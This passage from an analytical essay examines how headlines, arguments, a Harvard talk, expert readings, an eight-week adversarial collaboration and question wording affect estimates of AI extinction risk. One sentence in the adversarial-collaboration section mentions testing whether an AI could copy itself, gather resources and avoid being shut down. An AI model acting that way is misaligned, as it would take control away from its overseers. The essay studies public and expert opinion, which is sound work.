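where $s_k$ is the share of people who answer $k$ or higher. A rise of 0.25 to 0.28 points therefore adds 6 to 7 percentage points to the average share. On the ten-point scale, which has nine such shares, the same calculation gives about 3 points. YouGov's concern share also counts everyone above a cut-off, and it fell by ten points before regaining nine. Five headlines thus had between a third and two thirds of the effect needed to explain the swing in the polls.

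But that compares people who have just read five alarming headlines with people who have read none. If a third of adults regularly saw such stories in 2023 and nobody did in late 2024, the loss of a 7-point effect would lower the national figure by only about 2 points. News coverage could explain the whole swing only if its effects accumulated over months, or if people who never read the stories picked up the worry from those who did. Each participant took part in only one experiment, so the experiments can't show whether the effects accumulate or fade by the following week.

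It is also a little unclear what participants were rating. The capability question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, and a person can think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe but unlikely to cause one. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that the question mixed up likelihood and impact, and added separate questions about each. The clearest result is therefore not quite a change in how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

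The experiments mainly tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, and found no consistent evidence for it. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, so the public can apparently worry about both at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether one subject crowds out the other in institutions, where funding, expertise and regulators' time are limited. A government could drop extinction from its agenda to make room for other risks even if its voters remained just as worried about it.

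Arguments without the headlines also had a small effect. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, AI Impacts showed arguments about AI risk to about 570 people. When people saw only arguments for concern, their estimates of existential risk rose by an average of 1.3% (presumably percentage points). When they also saw counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. If that holds for news stories, the balance of coverage could matter as much as the amount, and a year of heavy coverage that includes many sceptics might not raise estimates.

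### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* studied a much stronger form of exposure. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, so Soares helped measure the persuasiveness of his own arguments.

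About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which was about the smallest shift the wide answer options allowed. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

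Newcomers moved the most.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the rise the arguments caused. People who have listened to a speaker for an hour may feel that a higher number is the expected answer, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares take the accompanying rise in confidence as a sign that people really updated their beliefs, but an hour with a confident speaker could make people feel surer whether or not his arguments were good. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they had all answered again without changing their minds, the mean rise would have been about 4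 points instead of 6.

The audience was also unusual, because its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A random sample might have been easier to persuade, because more people would have been new to the subject, or harder, because fewer would have been inclined to believe the argument.

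Before the talk, estimates were similar at every level of familiarity with the case, which suggests that the effect of exposure may not accumulate. If hearing the case once permanently added 12 points, people who had already heard a great deal about it should have started with higher estimates than newcomers. Newcomers' estimates were higher than the others' only after the talk. The effect of a first encounter may wear off, or newcomers who attend such a talk may be more anxious than most. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that a year of coverage has many times the effect of one evening.

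### Experts given something to read

Severin Field included an experiment in his 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and randomly assigned each participant one of four readings. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". The readings were a piece by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, and, as a baseline, a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

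Experts' answers moved slightly toward concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the different readings had similar effects. Field suggests that experts' outlooks are too coherent for a short text to change. Some experts were openly scornful of the readings, and one complained that the text extrapolated "naively from a graph".

The experiment was too small to show that experts are harder to move than the public. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per group. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, so the margin of error for the difference between two groups' final answers is

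$$1.96 \times 1.19 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{22}+\frac{1}{22}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}$$

on a five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after would narrow that, though probably not to the 0.25 points that Hoes and Gilardi found with thousands of people. Headlines could have exactly the same effect on experts as on everyone else and Field's experiment would quite likely have missed it.

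### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a far more intensive project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others. The institute chose sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and concerned participants whom it expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

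The two sides debated online for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with an opponent, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Both sides estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

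| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Karger and colleagues had also seen participants hold to their views in the 2022 tournament, but slow replies and anonymous teammates could explain that result. In this project, both sides could summarize the opposing case well and still disagreed by a factor of more than 150. The persistent disagreement may partly reflect how adversarial collaborations usually go. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and about 41% said it was complicated.

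#### Attention lowered some estimates

Six of the 11 people in the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics were not the main reason. Three of the six said they had lowered theirs because the public and policymakers were responding to the danger more seriously than they had expected. One went from 60% to 30%, citing a shift in public consciousness and a statement by "most of the leading figures", presumably the extinction statement of 30 May. The other two went from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. Together, these three changes account for about three quarters of the fall in the group's mean.

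This is the reverse of what the tracking hypothesis predicts. Attention can make a disaster seem more likely by bringing it to mind, but someone who already takes the danger seriously may think attention makes a disaster less likely because it leads to regulation. For that person, the veto of SB 1047 and the Paris summit would be reasons to raise an estimate just as the press was losing interest. If a survey includes both kinds of people, the two effects could partly cancel out and keep the average stable. Three people are far too few to show how common this reaction is, but the fact that it occurs is a reason not to treat a flat average as proof that nobody responded to the news.

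The sceptics showed no clear response to one of the busiest periods of coverage the subject has had. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more raised an estimate only to correct a typing error.

#### What they still disagreed about

The two sides largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that some severe outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, would occur within the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

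The argument about survivors in remote places explains only part of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which would leave billions alive, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who can point to precedent. Another agreed that this probably explained the disagreement, but replied that an argument is probably weak if it can't persuade people with good forecasting records. Both points seem right, which may be why eight weeks weren't enough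 to resolve the disagreement.

Participants also looked for questions, to be settled before 2030, whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points only to 21.5. But sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behavior would move them more than theory. If they raised their estimates after the incidents of 2026, that would fit what they had said, and would not necessarily mean they were following the headlines.

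Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because a respected colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence than because people want to conform. For either reason, a change of opinion could spread among experts who ignore the news.

### Percentages and odds

These effects are all much smaller than the one the Forecasting Research Institute found when it changed how it asked the public about extinction. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, it listed ten familiar probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

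| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Few people have a number in mind for human extinction before someone asks, so they probably start with a feeling such as "possible, but very unlikely" and look for an answer that matches it. The same feeling can lead to an answer of 2% or 1 in 30 million, depending on whether the question asks for a percentage or odds. People usually hear percentages about elections and rain, where nearly every figure lies between 5% and 95%, so 2% already sounds very small, and hardly anyone would think of typing 0.0000033%, the equivalent of 1 in 30 million. They usually hear odds about lotteries and lightning, so 1 in 50 sounds alarmingly likely even though it equals 2%.

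The list of examples probably matters too. Someone who has just read that a baby has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president may decide that the end of humanity is even less likely and give longer odds. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. A commenter on the study proposed testing this by giving one group the rare examples as percentages and another group common examples as odds, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6).

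The smaller answers may be no closer to what people believe, because an example of 1 in 10 million can lower answers just as a percentage box can raise them. It is safer to conclude that many of these respondents had no stable probability in mind.

Experts should be less affected, because many of them had thought about the question before. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the tournament's participants to be less affected, but a critic replied that a 750,000-fold effect could shrink a great deal and still be enormous. If the format inflated researchers' answers only tenfold, their 5% would be 0.5% without that inflation. The institute's survey of the public can't show how large the effect is for researchers, just as an experiment with ordinary readers can't show how an AI researcher responds to a year of headlines.

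### What this means for comparing surveys

A tenfold effect would be larger than any change over time in researchers' or forecasters' estimates, so a difference between two differently worded surveys is very weak evidence of whether anyone changed their mind. Much smaller changes than a switch to odds can also matter. PulseAugur reports that in the AI Impacts experiment, both the estimates people first gave and the size of the later shift depended on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button. In the survey at Harvard, six of the seven answer options were for probabilities of 5% or more. The differences between question variants in AI Impacts' survey of researchers are mild by comparison.

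Asking the same question repeatedly avoids much of this problem. Suppose a format multiplies everyone's real estimate $b$ by some factor $k$, so that they report $a = kb$. The ratio between two rounds is then

$$\frac{a_2}{a_1} = \frac{k\,b_2}{k\,b_1} = \frac{b_2}{b_1}$$

and the distortion cancels out. YouGov's question about concern doesn't ask for a number at all, so this particular distortion can't affect it, though it has others.

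The cancellation fails if the response format hides changes in small estimates. Someone whose real estimate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 may write 1% both times, because 1% is the smallest number that comes to mind. Reported percentages can therefore look stable over time even if the lowest real estimates fall tenfold.

It also fails if $k$ changes, and attention itself could change $k$. In 2022 most people had never heard anyone put a probability on AI catastrophe. Since then, news stories have repeatedly quoted figures such as Hinton's 10% to 20%. These figures may affect survey respondents much as the lightning example did, by suggesting what a sensible answer looks like. A person who read such a story might answer 10% instead of 2%, even if their belief about the risk and their level of worry hadn't changed.
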